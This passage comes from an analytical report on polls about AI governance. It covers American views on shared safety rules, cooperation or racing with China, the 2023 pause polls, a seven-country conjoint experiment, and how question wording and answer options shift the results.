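The question therefore can't show whom people would choose if only one body could write the rules. It is more useful for measuring how many people want rival companies to share rules. If all of the 97 per cent chose at least one answer, at most 16 per cent wanted only company-by-company rules, and at least 81 per cent chose an answer with common rules.

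This comes close to support for bounded competition, because companies could keep competing under either of the popular answers. Common rules also make caution less of a competitive disadvantage. A company that spends three months on safety tests loses ground to a rival that skips them, but not to one that has to do the same.

But Gallup asked about "AI" and did not mention speed or competition, so some respondents may have been thinking of privacy rules for chatbots. A code that companies write for themselves might not bind anyone, since a company could abandon it if doing so became profitable.

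Gallup also asked who should test AI systems before companies release them. Independent experts were chosen by 72 per cent of respondents, the government by 48 per cent and the companies themselves by 37 per cent, so at least 20 per cent chose both independent experts and the government. Outside testing is a fairly direct form of shared standard if the same experts apply the same tests to every company, though Gallup didn't say what would happen to a system that failed.

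Quinnipiac's poll from the autumn of 2026 offers stronger evidence. According to El Balad, 86 per cent of Americans supported making AI companies comply with independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Since 69 per cent considered competition with China important, at least 55 per cent must have held both views, so a majority wanted both binding limits and continued competition. But this covers only the domestic half of bounded competition, because neither answer shows whether people would want Chinese companies to meet the same standards, or would drop the American ones if the Chinese refused.

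The poll came out after President Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary safety measures, including independent evaluations of AI models and regular meetings on best practices. That arrangement resembles the shared rules that 53 per cent of Gallup's respondents wanted companies to write. But the 86 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll supported an obligation, and 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Some people who favour companies cooperating on rules probably wouldn't trust them to enforce those rules.

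The AI Policy Institute asked eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI in June 2026. It reports that support ranged from 59 to 78 per cent and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) concludes that most voters want measures for the safe deployment of AI, rather than an outright ban or no rules. This is a fair reading of the answers, but people who support safety tests may also support a ban.

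Fox News, by contrast, reported in December 2025 that voters agreed on little about who should regulate AI. If Fox made them pick a single regulator, people who wanted common rules would have been split among the possible regulators, while Gallup's respondents could choose two. CBS News found in September 2026 that Americans thought companies and the government should manage AI together, which fits the nearly equal shares in Gallup's survey. People seem to agree more on having common rules than on who should write them.

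### Allies as partners in a race

Gallup also asked how the United States should develop its AI technology. Forty-two per cent of respondents preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 per cent preferred a smaller group of the closest allies, and 14 per cent preferred working independently. The remaining 25 per cent presumably had no opinion. Among those who chose one of the three options, 81 per cent wanted the country to work with allies.

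Vigers and Lall call this a preference for "multilateralism" that holds in both parties but is much stronger among Democrats. The broad coalition appealed to 58 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans, though only 19 per cent of Republicans wanted the United States to work alone.

A respondent who wants above all to beat China could have chosen the broad coalition, because working with allies can be a way of racing China. The question was about advancing American technology, and allies have money, engineers and factories that would help. Forethought's proposed project to build AGI would leave China out at first, and the White House counts exports to allies as part of its plan to win.

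Others may have chosen it because they expect allies to insist on more safety, or because they like working with friendly countries. The same uncertainty affects RAND's result for multinational partnerships. A pollster could separate these views by asking people who favour a coalition whether they would invite China to join and whether the members should agree to slow down.

### Working with China, except on chips

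The US and Chinese governments had been discussing AI for some months when they announced their safety channel in September 2026. Their presidents had agreed in May to launch a dialogue between the two governments, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

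Proposals differ on what such a dialogue should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep it to a modest exchange of technical best practices on problems both countries face, such as cyberattacks, AI help with making weapons, and unreliable systems. They would avoid anything like an arms-control treaty. Much more ambitious proposals would have the two countries limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and track chips to check compliance. A poll that asked only about "an agreement with China on AI" would not distinguish between these proposals.

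At least two polls came at about the right time to ask about an agreement. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed people between 24 and 28 September, and the announcement came on the 25th. Quinnipiac published its poll about a week later. Published accounts of both report questions about competing with China but none about an agreement. They also don't say whether respondents had heard of the safety channel, so any effect it had on the answers is unknown. Comparing AP-NORC's early and late respondents wouldn't help much, because people who answer on the first day may differ from those who need several reminders.

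Polls about China in general find considerable support for cooperation. *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (Sagatelova and Guha, 2026) reports that 69 per cent of 1,000 registered voters wanted their government to work with China where the two countries' interests and concerns align, "rather than trying to stop China at every turn". Fewer than half as many had said something similar three years earlier. The poll was for Third Way, a centrist think tank that advises Democrats, and took place in the first week of May 2026.

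The wording makes cooperation easy to accept because it covers only areas where both sides want the same thing, and the alternative sounds tiring even to people who distrust China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked Americans whether to pursue friendly cooperation and engagement with China or actively work to limit its influence. Two-thirds of Democrats chose cooperation, up 19 points since 2024, compared with a third of Republicans. The Star's *US-China cooperation backed by most Americans, new national survey reveals* (2026) reports that the Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group, also found relatively broad support in June 2025 for cooperation on diplomatic issues that affect both countries.

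None of these questions mentioned AI. Voters might count AI safety among the areas where the two countries' interests align, and cyberattacks were one of voters' main worries about China in Sagatelova and Guha's poll. But they might also see AI as the main thing the two countries are competing over.

American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to end sales of advanced AI chips to China, surveyed 1,000 registered voters through YouGov from 1 to 5 May, just before the American and Chinese presidents met in Beijing. In the survey, 66 per cent wanted Trump to make a deal there to increase economic cooperation, and 12 per cent wanted him to take a hard line that would separate the two economies further. But 58 per cent wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33 per cent would sell only less advanced chips, and 9 per cent would sell the best ones. At least 24 per cent of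 the sample must therefore have wanted both a deal and a complete ban on chips.

Supporters of the ban cited the dangers of AI more often than the need to win a race. The survey asked people who opposed at least some chip sales which argument for restrictions was most convincing. Among those who wanted a complete ban, 44 per cent chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian government, while 17 per cent chose the argument that the United States is in a race and should build the biggest possible lead. Someone who fears what China might do with AI could reasonably want rules that bind China but doubt that China would obey them.

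In the same survey, 32 per cent said it was very important to win the AI race with China, and 18 per cent said it was somewhat important. (The think tank's summary gives the total as 54 per cent, but its chart and text give 50.) Another of the answers offered, chosen by 25 per cent, was that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from technological progress. That answer is optimistic about technology, so it may have appealed to people who see no need for an agreement as well as to people who want one.

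The closest thing to a poll on an AI treaty is one about weapons. In a University of Maryland survey in August 2025, 74 per cent of Americans wanted the United States to work for both a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, and an international agency to enforce it. Support did not differ significantly between the parties.

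| Poll | What respondents judged | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| University of Maryland, August 2025 | A treaty against lethal autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it | 74% |
| Sagatelova and Guha, May 2026 | Working with China where interests align | 69% |
| American Compass, May 2026 | A deal with China for more economic cooperation | 66% |
| American Compass, May 2026 | Selling China the most advanced AI chips | 9% |

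An agreement to slow down AGI might be less popular than the weapons treaty, because people would have to give up more. Few Americans expect to benefit personally from autonomous weapons, but many hope that AI will cure diseases. Support would also depend on what the United States offered in return. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) opposes any deal that gives China access to advanced chips in exchange for promises of more safety, and the answers on chip sales suggest that most voters would dislike such a deal too.

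### What if China didn't comply?

The usual objection to an agreement is that the United States would hold back while China either refused to sign or signed and carried on in secret. Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, 74 per cent of Americans did not trust China to keep an AI agreement.

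The first official talks between the two countries, held in Geneva in 2024, also went badly. The Carnegie Endowment says the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Only 5 per cent of Americans expect AI to improve relations between the two countries, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

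But distrust alone doesn't tell us whether someone should oppose an agreement. Suppose that a person gives a joint slowdown the value J, a race the value R, and a slowdown that only the United States observes the value S. If p is the probability that China complies, this person should prefer the agreement to a race when

pJ + (1 − p)S > R, or p > (R − S)/(J − S).

With J = 10, R = 4 and S = 2, any chance of compliance above 25 per cent is enough to justify signing. Someone who fears the technology more than China might hold these values. Someone who thinks falling behind China would be a disaster might set S at −10, and would then need the chance to be above 70 per cent. Two people who distrust China equally could therefore disagree about signing.

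Inspections would make China more likely to comply, which raises p, and would let the United States discover cheating sooner and resume its own work, which raises S. Support for an agreement could easily depend on whether people believe that inspections would work. No poll seems to have tested this by asking about a joint slowdown conditional on verification, or on China also slowing down.

The weapons survey comes closest, because its treaty included an agency to enforce it. Respondents also considered arguments for and against the treaty. Between 60 and 64 per cent found each argument against it convincing, including that limits on the United States and its allies could give an advantage to enemies that decided to use such weapons. Between 74 and 81 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing, including that the weapons were too likely to get out of control.

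Given these shares, at least 34 per cent of respondents found the argument about enemies convincing and still wanted the treaty. This suggests that many Americans can take the objection seriously without finding it decisive. It is unclear how much the enforcement agency contributed to support for the treaty, because the survey apparently didn't include a version without one.

The university's Program for Public Consultation had earlier used the same approach with 3,610 registered voters. It gave them detailed briefings and arguments that experts on each side had reviewed, then asked about several AI policies, including an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects. Such surveys work well for complicated proposals because respondents know what they are judging. But the results show what the public might think after some study, which could differ from what it thinks now.

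Other polls ask about restraint by the United States alone. In April 2026, a majority told Change Research that they preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China. These respondents would prefer a one-sided slowdown to a race (in the formula, S is greater than R). As long as they consider a joint slowdown better still, they don't need to trust China to support one.

The same majority might not support an agreement. The question was about domestic rules, which Congress could repeal if China pulled too far ahead. Some people may like strict American rules but object to a treaty that gives the Chinese government influence over those rules. Others may dislike the US slowing down alone but accept a slowdown if China slows down too.

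A joint slowdown would also tend to keep countries in their current positions in AI. In a Pew Research Center survey, more Americans said China was ahead in AI than said the United States was, and some who see China ahead might not want their country to stay behind. A pollster could test this by asking one random group about a slowdown by the United States alone, a second about a joint slowdown, and a third about a joint slowdown with inspections.

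### National or international rules in seven countries

Decisions by the leading AI countries would also affect people outside the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report an experiment in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults from its online panels, at least 2,000 in each country, with quotas for age, gender and education.

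The researchers used a conjoint experiment, a method that shows which features of a proposal make people choose it. Respondents compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal had three features that varied at random:

- its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation;
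- either government authorities or technology firms would develop it;
- it would regulate AI at either the national or the international level.

Respondents chose the proposal they preferred in each pair and rated both from 1 to 7. The features varied at random, so proposals for international rules were otherwise the same, on average, as proposals for national ones. If people chose the international proposals more often, the word "international" must have been the reason.

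Across the seven countries, people were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety instead of innovation, but only about 3 points more likely if it had international instead of national rules. In 43 per cent of pairs, both proposals had the same level of regulation. For the other pairs, the 3-point difference implies that people chose the international proposal about 52.6 per cent of the time (50 + 1.5/0.57). By the same calculation, they chose safety over innovation in about 60.5 per cent of the pairs where the proposals differed on that aim.

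People preferred international rules only slightly, and the strength of that preference depended on how many proposals they had already seen. The gap was 2.8 points larger in the last of the three subjects than in the first, which is nearly as much as the average gap. People asked a single question about international AI rules may therefore show an even weaker preference than these averages suggest.

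The countries are also divided, which the average does not show. The table gives the direction of each country's preferences and its average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Who should develop the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Government | No clear preference |
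| Germany | 5.30 | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | No clear preference | International |

Of the seven countries surveyed, only in China and the United States, the two that lead in AI, did people not prefer international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg see a parallel with trade and environmental policy, where public preferences often reflect a country's competitive position. Common rules would take more freedom from a leading country, while people in countries that mostly use foreign AI may see international rules as their only way to influence it. This explanation is reasonable, but seven countries are too few to confirm it, and China and the United States differ from the other five in many other ways.

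Among the individual characteristics the study tested, people's attitudes to international cooperation in general mattered more than whether they were on the left or right. People who thought their country should work with others on global problems, even at some cost to its sovereignty, preferred international rules, while those who disagreed had essentially no preference.

In the experiment, Americans had no clear preference for international rules even in warfare, where people in most other countries preferred them most strongly. This can be reconciled with the 74 per cent who wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the alternatives were different. Maryland's respondents chose between a treaty and no treaty, while the experiment offered a choice between international and national regulation. An American who wants controls on military AI, but doesn't care who imposes them, would support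 the treaty and show no preference in the experiment.

Gallup's result about allies fits for a similar reason. An American can want to develop AI with Britain and Japan and still not want international rules, especially if "international" brings to mind the United Nations or China. The experiment didn't specify which countries would take part or whether the rules would slow anyone down. It covered everyday and military uses of AI, not AGI, so it can't show how many Britons or Germans want to slow a race to build AGI.

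### Comparing the Chinese answers

Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to differences in how people in each country use rating scales, not to greater enthusiasm. The ratings are therefore a poor basis for comparing countries, and the same differences may partly explain why China ranked first for agreeing that AI requires regulation. The choices between pairs are more comparable, because respondents had to pick one proposal even if they liked both.

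Chinese respondents most liked proposals for government authority at the national level, whether these aimed at safety or innovation, but their support for safety rules that governments develop internationally was fairly similar to that in Europe and the United States. Safety had a smaller advantage over innovation in China than in the Western countries, and with weighted answers it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

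The Chinese sample was also unusually well educated. The highest education group made up 46 per cent of it, compared with 25 per cent of the German sample. No Chinese respondent had a weight below 0.75, so this group still made up at least 34 per cent of the sample after weighting. If the group consists of people with a university education, that is far above their share of the Chinese population. The results therefore mostly reflect the views of educated people in China who use the internet and join survey panels.

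Political pressure is harder to assess. People in an authoritarian state may hesitate to criticise their government, even in an anonymous survey. This could have increased the preference for government authority, which was larger in China than anywhere else. The format gives respondents some protection, because choosing a proposal with three features doesn't reveal which one mattered. Chinese respondents repeating the official position also wouldn't explain their preference for national rules, since their government has promoted global AI governance since 2023.

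In the experiment, Chinese respondents were not asked whether they wanted to race the United States or would accept limits that Americans also accepted. Someone who prefers national rules could hold either view, since each country could pass its own law to carry out a common agreement.

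## How wording and information change the answers

People's answers about AI seem to depend more on which alternatives a pollster offers than on which arguments they hear first. Two experiments, one about an AI arms race in 2018 and one about a pause in 2023, gave different arguments to randomly assigned groups, and support changed by only a few points. In a 2026 survey, support for a ban differed by 42 points depending on the alternative offered. The best-known evidence that the argument about China changes minds is a 14-point rise in support for developing AI quickly, but it comes from a poll that did not randomly assign people to groups.

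### Agreeing, staying neutral and not knowing

Agree-or-disagree questions can overstate support because some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster shows them, out of politeness or to finish sooner. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 82 per cent of likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. Support was lower, at 59 to 78 per cent, on the survey's other questions about AI oversight, which asked voters to support or oppose a policy or to choose between two approaches.

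The habit of agreeing may explain only a little of that gap, because hardly anyone has a reason to oppose an off switch. Americans also reject some statements about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe (2019) report that 27 per cent agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, while 49 per cent disagreed. A pollster could measure the habit by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, such as that companies should be free to build AI smarter than humans before they can control it. If 82 per cent agreed with the original and 30 per cent with its opposite, at least 12 per cent would probably have agreed with whichever statement they were given.

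A neutral answer attracts both people with mixed feelings and people with no feelings either way. Zhang and Dafoe asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. This is close to AGI. They found that 31 per cent of Americans supported developing it, 27 per cent opposed it, 29 per cent neither supported nor opposed it and 12 per cent didn't know. If the last two answers had not been available, either side could have come out well ahead.

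Fewer people also choose the neutral answer when there are mild answers on either side of it. In early 2023, 46 per cent of Americans told Monmouth University that AI would do equal amounts of harm and good. A few months later, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked a similar question with more gradations of good and harm, and only 19 per cent chose the middle. The share expecting more good than harm was 9 per cent in Monmouth's poll and 48 per cent in the later one. The extra answers can't explain all of that difference, since the share expecting more harm also fell, from 41 to 31 per cent. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which sounds more threatening than a translation tool. The labels on a scale also affect answers, as the different ratings of American leadership in the RAND and Pew Research Center surveys showed.

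Many people say they are unsure when a survey gives them that option. A third did when Pew Research Center asked whether the United States or China was more advanced in AI. Zhang and Dafoe based their question about jobs on one that the US National Science Foundation had asked until 2003, and found that the share answering "don't know" had risen by 18 points. The change from telephone to online surveying may explain some of the rise, though the evidence is mixed on whether people say "don't know" more often online. The newer question also mentioned AI, which respondents may have found harder to judge than the "computers and factory automation" in the older one.

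If a poll doesn't offer "not sure", some people who have no opinion will pick an answer anyway, which researchers call a non-attitude. Other respondents give unreliable answers because they aren't paying attention. In the 2018 survey that Zhang and Dafoe ran for the Center for the Governance of AI, one random group had to pick the applications that use robotics from a list that included "social robots" and "industrial robots". Respondents who hurried through the survey were more likely to leave those two out.

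Answers like these make unpopular options look more popular than they are. Suppose that a share g of respondents choose between two answers at random, and that a share s of the others want speed. The poll will then report this share for speed:

(1 − g)s + g/2

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 19 per cent of respondents chose rapid development over careful development. If a fifth of them had answered at random, only about 11 per cent of the rest would have preferred rapid development. On a question with five answers, random answers from a fifth of respondents would add 4 points to each, which is most of the 5 per cent who typically choose the fastest course. But people without an opinion may instead choose whatever sounds sensible, which would make the careful answer look more popular than it is.

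Rethink Priorities warned that answers to questions about AI risk might be "pseudo-opinions". In its poll, 72 per cent of Americans said they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects. Many people who answer questions about AI pauses and races have probably thought little about either.

### Earlier questions and rival answers

Earlier questions can influence answers to later ones by suggesting ideas to respondents. After YouGov's first poll on AI and human extinction in April 2023, critics said it had frightened respondents by first asking about a pause and mentioning "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran a second poll that asked about extinction before the pause, listed eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. In both polls, 46 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned.

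The order of the questions made no visible difference, which is reassuring, but YouGov changed several things at once, and two changes could have cancelled out. The second poll also suggests that mentioning a danger increases concern about it. In that poll, 43 per cent were concerned about the end of the human race in general, but 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it, even though anyone who fears extinction by nuclear war has reason to fear extinction. Surveys that list dangers before asking about policy, as the Future of Life Institute's did, could therefore still make people more cautious.

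The alternatives offered seem to matter far more. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters about banning systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21 per cent chose the ban and 66 per cent chose the standards. A campaigner on either side of the debate over a ban could therefore truthfully cite this survey in support.

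Neither claim is complete. The voters who preferred a ban to no regulation disliked having no rules, but most of them evidently preferred standards to either option. The institute interprets the results the same way. Its standards option was especially attractive because it specifically covered bioweapons and AI that evades human control. A vaguer promise of standards would probably have drawn fewer votes away from the ban.

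By comparison, the format of the question made little difference when the policy stayed roughly the same. When the institute asked about a formal review process before companies release a model, 65 per cent supported it. When it asked people to choose between a formal review like the one for new drugs and a "light touch", 68 per cent chose the review.

Mentioning a drawback should reduce support, but its effect is hard to separate from the rest of the question. The research group AI Impacts lists a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 49 per cent supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. In April 2023, around six in ten had supported a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". Some people may object to legal force, but the earlier proposal was also easier to accept because it was shorter and vaguer.

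### Three messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe's survey of 2,000 adults, which YouGov conducted from 6 to 14 June 2018, contains the most direct test of arguments for and against racing China. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out the most interesting result afterwards. The questions were mainly about military AI, not AGI.

All respondents first read that analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. About a quarter read nothing more. The others also read one of three messages:

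- National advantage: military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more and work with companies to stay ahead. A leaked memo from a National Security Council official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- Danger of war: the two countries may rush to deploy military systems they don't understand, and an accident could escalate to nuclear weapons. Elon Musk warns of a third world war.
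- Common humanity: the same warning about accidents, but with Stephen Hawking in place of Musk. Hawking says AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but also that researchers can create AI "for the good of the world".

Respondents then rated their agreement with two statements, shown in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if this meant "giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". The examples of cooperation were joint research and common safety standards.

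| What people read after the opening | Invest: agree | Invest: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| National advantage | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Danger of war | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

About half of each group agreed with each statement, and most of the rest were neutral or unsure. Whether a person agreed with one statement was almost unrelated to whether they agreed with the other. The correlation was −0.05, where −1 would mean that support for one always came with opposition to the other. Zhang and Dafoe conclude that many people don't see the two policies as mutually exclusive. Some people may also have agreed with both out of habit, although each statement mentioned a downside.

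Zhang and Dafoe also say that 29 per cent of those who favoured cooperation favoured investment too. That seems too low, because with such a weak correlation the overlap would be around half. The 29 per cent may be a share of the whole sample.

Only the warning about war had a statistically significant effect, and only on investment. The share who agreed fell by 3 points, from 49 to 46 per cent. Zhang and Dafoe report a 27 per cent decrease in agreement, but this figure probably refers to people's average score on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Among those who gave an opinion, that average fell by roughly 30 per cent, from about 0.62 to 0.43. The message mostly weakened strong support and increased opposition. The share who strongly agreed fell from 23 to 18 per cent, while the share who disagreed rose from 14 to 20.

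Even that effect could be due to chance. Three messages and two statements give six comparisons, and even if no message had any effect, the chance of at least one comparison looking significant at the 5 per cent level would be roughly one in four. The common-humanity message also contained the same warning about accidents but did not reduce support for investment. Perhaps Hawking's optimism reassured people, or perhaps it was Musk's mention of a world war that worried them.

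The message about national advantage did not increase support for investment. Every group, including the one that read no message, had just read about the billions China is spending, so the experiment shows that a further argument for keeping ahead added little, not that mentioning China has no effect. The groups were also small, at about 500 people each. The margin of error on a difference between two of them is about 6 points for answers near 50 per cent, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 4 or 5 points.

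### Asking again after mentioning China

A much larger effect appears in America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). The Republican polling firm McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich360, former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich's company, surveyed 2,000 registered voters online from 11 to 14 May 2024.

Voters first chose between policies that allow Americans to develop AI "as quickly as possible" and policies that limit its development. Nineteen per cent chose speed, 66 per cent chose limits, and 15 per cent didn't know. The same voters then read that a slowdown at home might give the world lead in AI to "China and the Chinese Communist Party", and were asked whether a Chinese lead or rapid American development was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Forty-three per cent chose a Chinese lead and 36 per cent chose rapid American development.

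On the next question, 74 per cent said they had no trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply with international agreements to limit AI, 14 per cent trusted it somewhat and 4 per cent trusted it a great deal. The question had no option for people with only a little trust, so some of the 74 per cent may have had a little. Naming the party instead of China probably also lowered trust.

Finally, voters answered the opening question again, and 33 per cent chose speed while 50 per cent chose limits. America's New Majority Project concludes that the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions, but that rapid development remains a minority position. Its report also says that 14 per cent of Americans changed their opinion, but that figure is only the net gain for speed. Support for limits fell by 16 points, so at least 16 per cent of voters must have changed their answer,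 and more if some switched to limits.

We can't tell how much of the change was due to the argument about China. Anyone who hears the same question twice in a few minutes, with "Now" at the start and two questions about the Chinese Communist Party in between, can guess what the pollster is interested in, and some people will give the answer they think is wanted. People with no firm view may also give a different answer the second time, whatever comes in between. Others will repeat their first answer to avoid seeming inconsistent, which would hide some of the argument's effect.

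Assigning voters to groups at random avoids these problems. The pollster could have asked 1,000 voters the question about speed at the start, and the other 1,000 only after the questions about China. Nobody would have had an earlier answer to repeat or revise, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 4 points between the groups. If 19 per cent of one group and 33 per cent of the other had chosen speed, the questions about China would almost certainly have caused the difference. Voters in this poll heard no counterargument, so a third group could have read about the dangers of a race instead of being asked about China.

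Differences between age groups suggest that the argument had some effect. Support for speed rose from 14 to 30 per cent among baby boomers and older voters, but only from 34 to 35 per cent in Generation Z. The youngest were also the least likely to call Chinese leadership the greater risk, at 23 per cent. Merely hearing the question twice would not obviously explain why the youngest changed their answers so much less.

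Five weeks later the AI Policy Institute asked about the same rivalry, in the poll that TIME reported. The institute's wording made caution sound attractive, while two questions in the Gingrich group's poll reminded respondents of the threat from China. Yet neither poll found a majority for speed. Support was 33 per cent in the Gingrich group's poll and 23 per cent in the institute's question about gaining a decisive advantage over China.

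### The pause polls of 2023

On 3 April 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, and quoted the leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Sixty-nine per cent said they would support it.

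This wording presents only one side of the argument, with the authority of 1,000 experts behind it. To test whether that affected the answers, YouGov's second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April, randomly showed each respondent one of three versions. The first had no arguments, the second repeated the original question, and the third added that critics said the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits.

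Rethink Priorities repeated the question later that month with 2,444 adults from the online platform Prolific and adjusted the results to match the population. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, to put less pressure on them to agree, and also gave the opposing view of other technology leaders. The last column of the table excludes respondents who were neutral or unsure.

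| Poll and wording | Support a pause | Oppose | Neutral or unsure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April: signatories' case only | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: no arguments | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: signatories' case only | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April: both sides | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Rethink Priorities, April: both sides | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |

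YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested. Each version had only about 330 respondents, and the margin of error on the difference between two versions is more than 7 points, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

The biggest difference among YouGov's results is between two polls that used the same wording. Support for a pause, as measured by the original question, fell from 69 to 61 per cent in about a week, more than chance would easily explain. News of the letter may have faded. The second poll was also longer and covered only citizens, and respondents had already considered nine ways humanity might end before they were asked about a pause. If thinking about extinction makes people want a pause, the effect was too weak to prevent the fall.

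Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral wording may explain why it found less support for a pause, but the answer options are at least as likely an explanation. A fifth of its respondents chose a neutral answer, which YouGov's polls apparently didn't offer, and many of them might otherwise have said that they somewhat supported a pause. But among people who took a side, support was still 8 points lower than in YouGov's balanced version, so the neutral answer can't explain the whole difference. The wording and the different sample may both have contributed.

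Supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in all five results, so the 2023 majority for a pause is unlikely to have depended on the wording of one question. However, none of these questions mentioned China or asked what should happen if other countries carried on.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned people to see or not see the argument about China. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg randomly varied the aim, author and level of AI rules, but not whether a rival country was ahead or would follow the same rules. Change Research mentioned the loss of America's lead as a possible downside of stricter rules in April 2026, but its published account doesn't describe a comparison group that answered without seeing that downside. The AI Policy Institute tested several wordings in June 2026, but used them to compare kinds of oversight.

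### Adding two answers to a published question

Such a test could look like the question Fox News put to voters in December 2025, which asked them to choose between careful development and rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and other nations. Someone who wanted to compete with China under common safety rules had no suitable answer.

A fuller version would keep both of Fox's answers and add two more:

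- Keep competing with China and other nations, but under safety standards that all of them must meet
- Not sure

Adding a "not sure" option should lower both of the original shares. About 12 per cent might choose it, since 11 per cent were unsure when Gallup asked about rules and speed, and 15 per cent didn't know when America's New Majority Project first asked about speed and limits. It's hard to predict which share would fall more. People without a view may have picked "careful" because it sounds responsible, but the difference between Gallup's result and Fox's suggests that the share choosing speed could fall more.

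The answer about shared standards should also draw people from both sides. Many who chose "careful" also want their country to compete, and some who chose "rapid" would presumably accept limits that also applied to China. Most of the people who switched would come from the careful side, because it is four times as large. Some would not switch because they distrust China and might consider the standards unrealistic. Adding that inspectors would check every country should make the answer more popular by reducing that doubt.

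The table shows how much this could change the headline result. The assumptions, chosen only for illustration, are that 12 per cent of people are unsure, that they come from the two sides in proportion to each side's size, and that four in ten of the remaining people on each side prefer shared standards.

| Version of the question | Careful | Rapid | Shared standards | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
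| Fox News's result | 80% | 19% | Not offered | 1% (volunteered) |
| With "not sure" | 71% | 17% | Not offered | 12% |
| With "not sure" and shared standards | 43% | 10% | 35% | 12% |

In the last version, careful development no longer has a majority and its lead over speed has fallen from 61 points to 33, although nobody has become less cautious. The ratio between the two is still about four to one. Someone comparing the published result with the longer version could mistake the effect of two extra answer options for a change in public opinion.

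The shared standards option might also attract people who have no real view, because it looks like a compromise between the other two. A pollster should therefore test the additions separately as well as together, by dividing 2,000 respondents at random between four versions of the question: the original, one with "not sure", one with shared standards, and one with both. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two shares near 75 per cent would be about 5 points, which is precise enough to detect the changes in the table. If the shared standards option did much better when "not sure" was missing, part of its support would come from people who had no opinion.

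## Who holds the majority and minority positions

Americans who would let companies keep developing AI as they do now tend to be young and male. Americans who care most about their country leading in AI tend to be older, so support for a race seems to come from two partly different groups. Democrats and Republicans agree more about safety rules than about national leadership in AI. In November 2026, very few people voted mainly because of AI, although more than half of voters counted it as a factor.

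### The people who would carry on as now

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 17 per cent of respondents accepted development of expert-level AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The table compares them with those who wanted proof of safety or no development, and with those whose position Bryson Gillette called ambiguous.

| Expert-level AI | Proof of safety first, or never | Ambiguous | Carry on |
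|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults | 57% | 22% | 17% |
| Sex | 56% women | 56% men | 64% men |
| Age | 44% are 55 or older | 33% are under 35 | 34% are under 35 |
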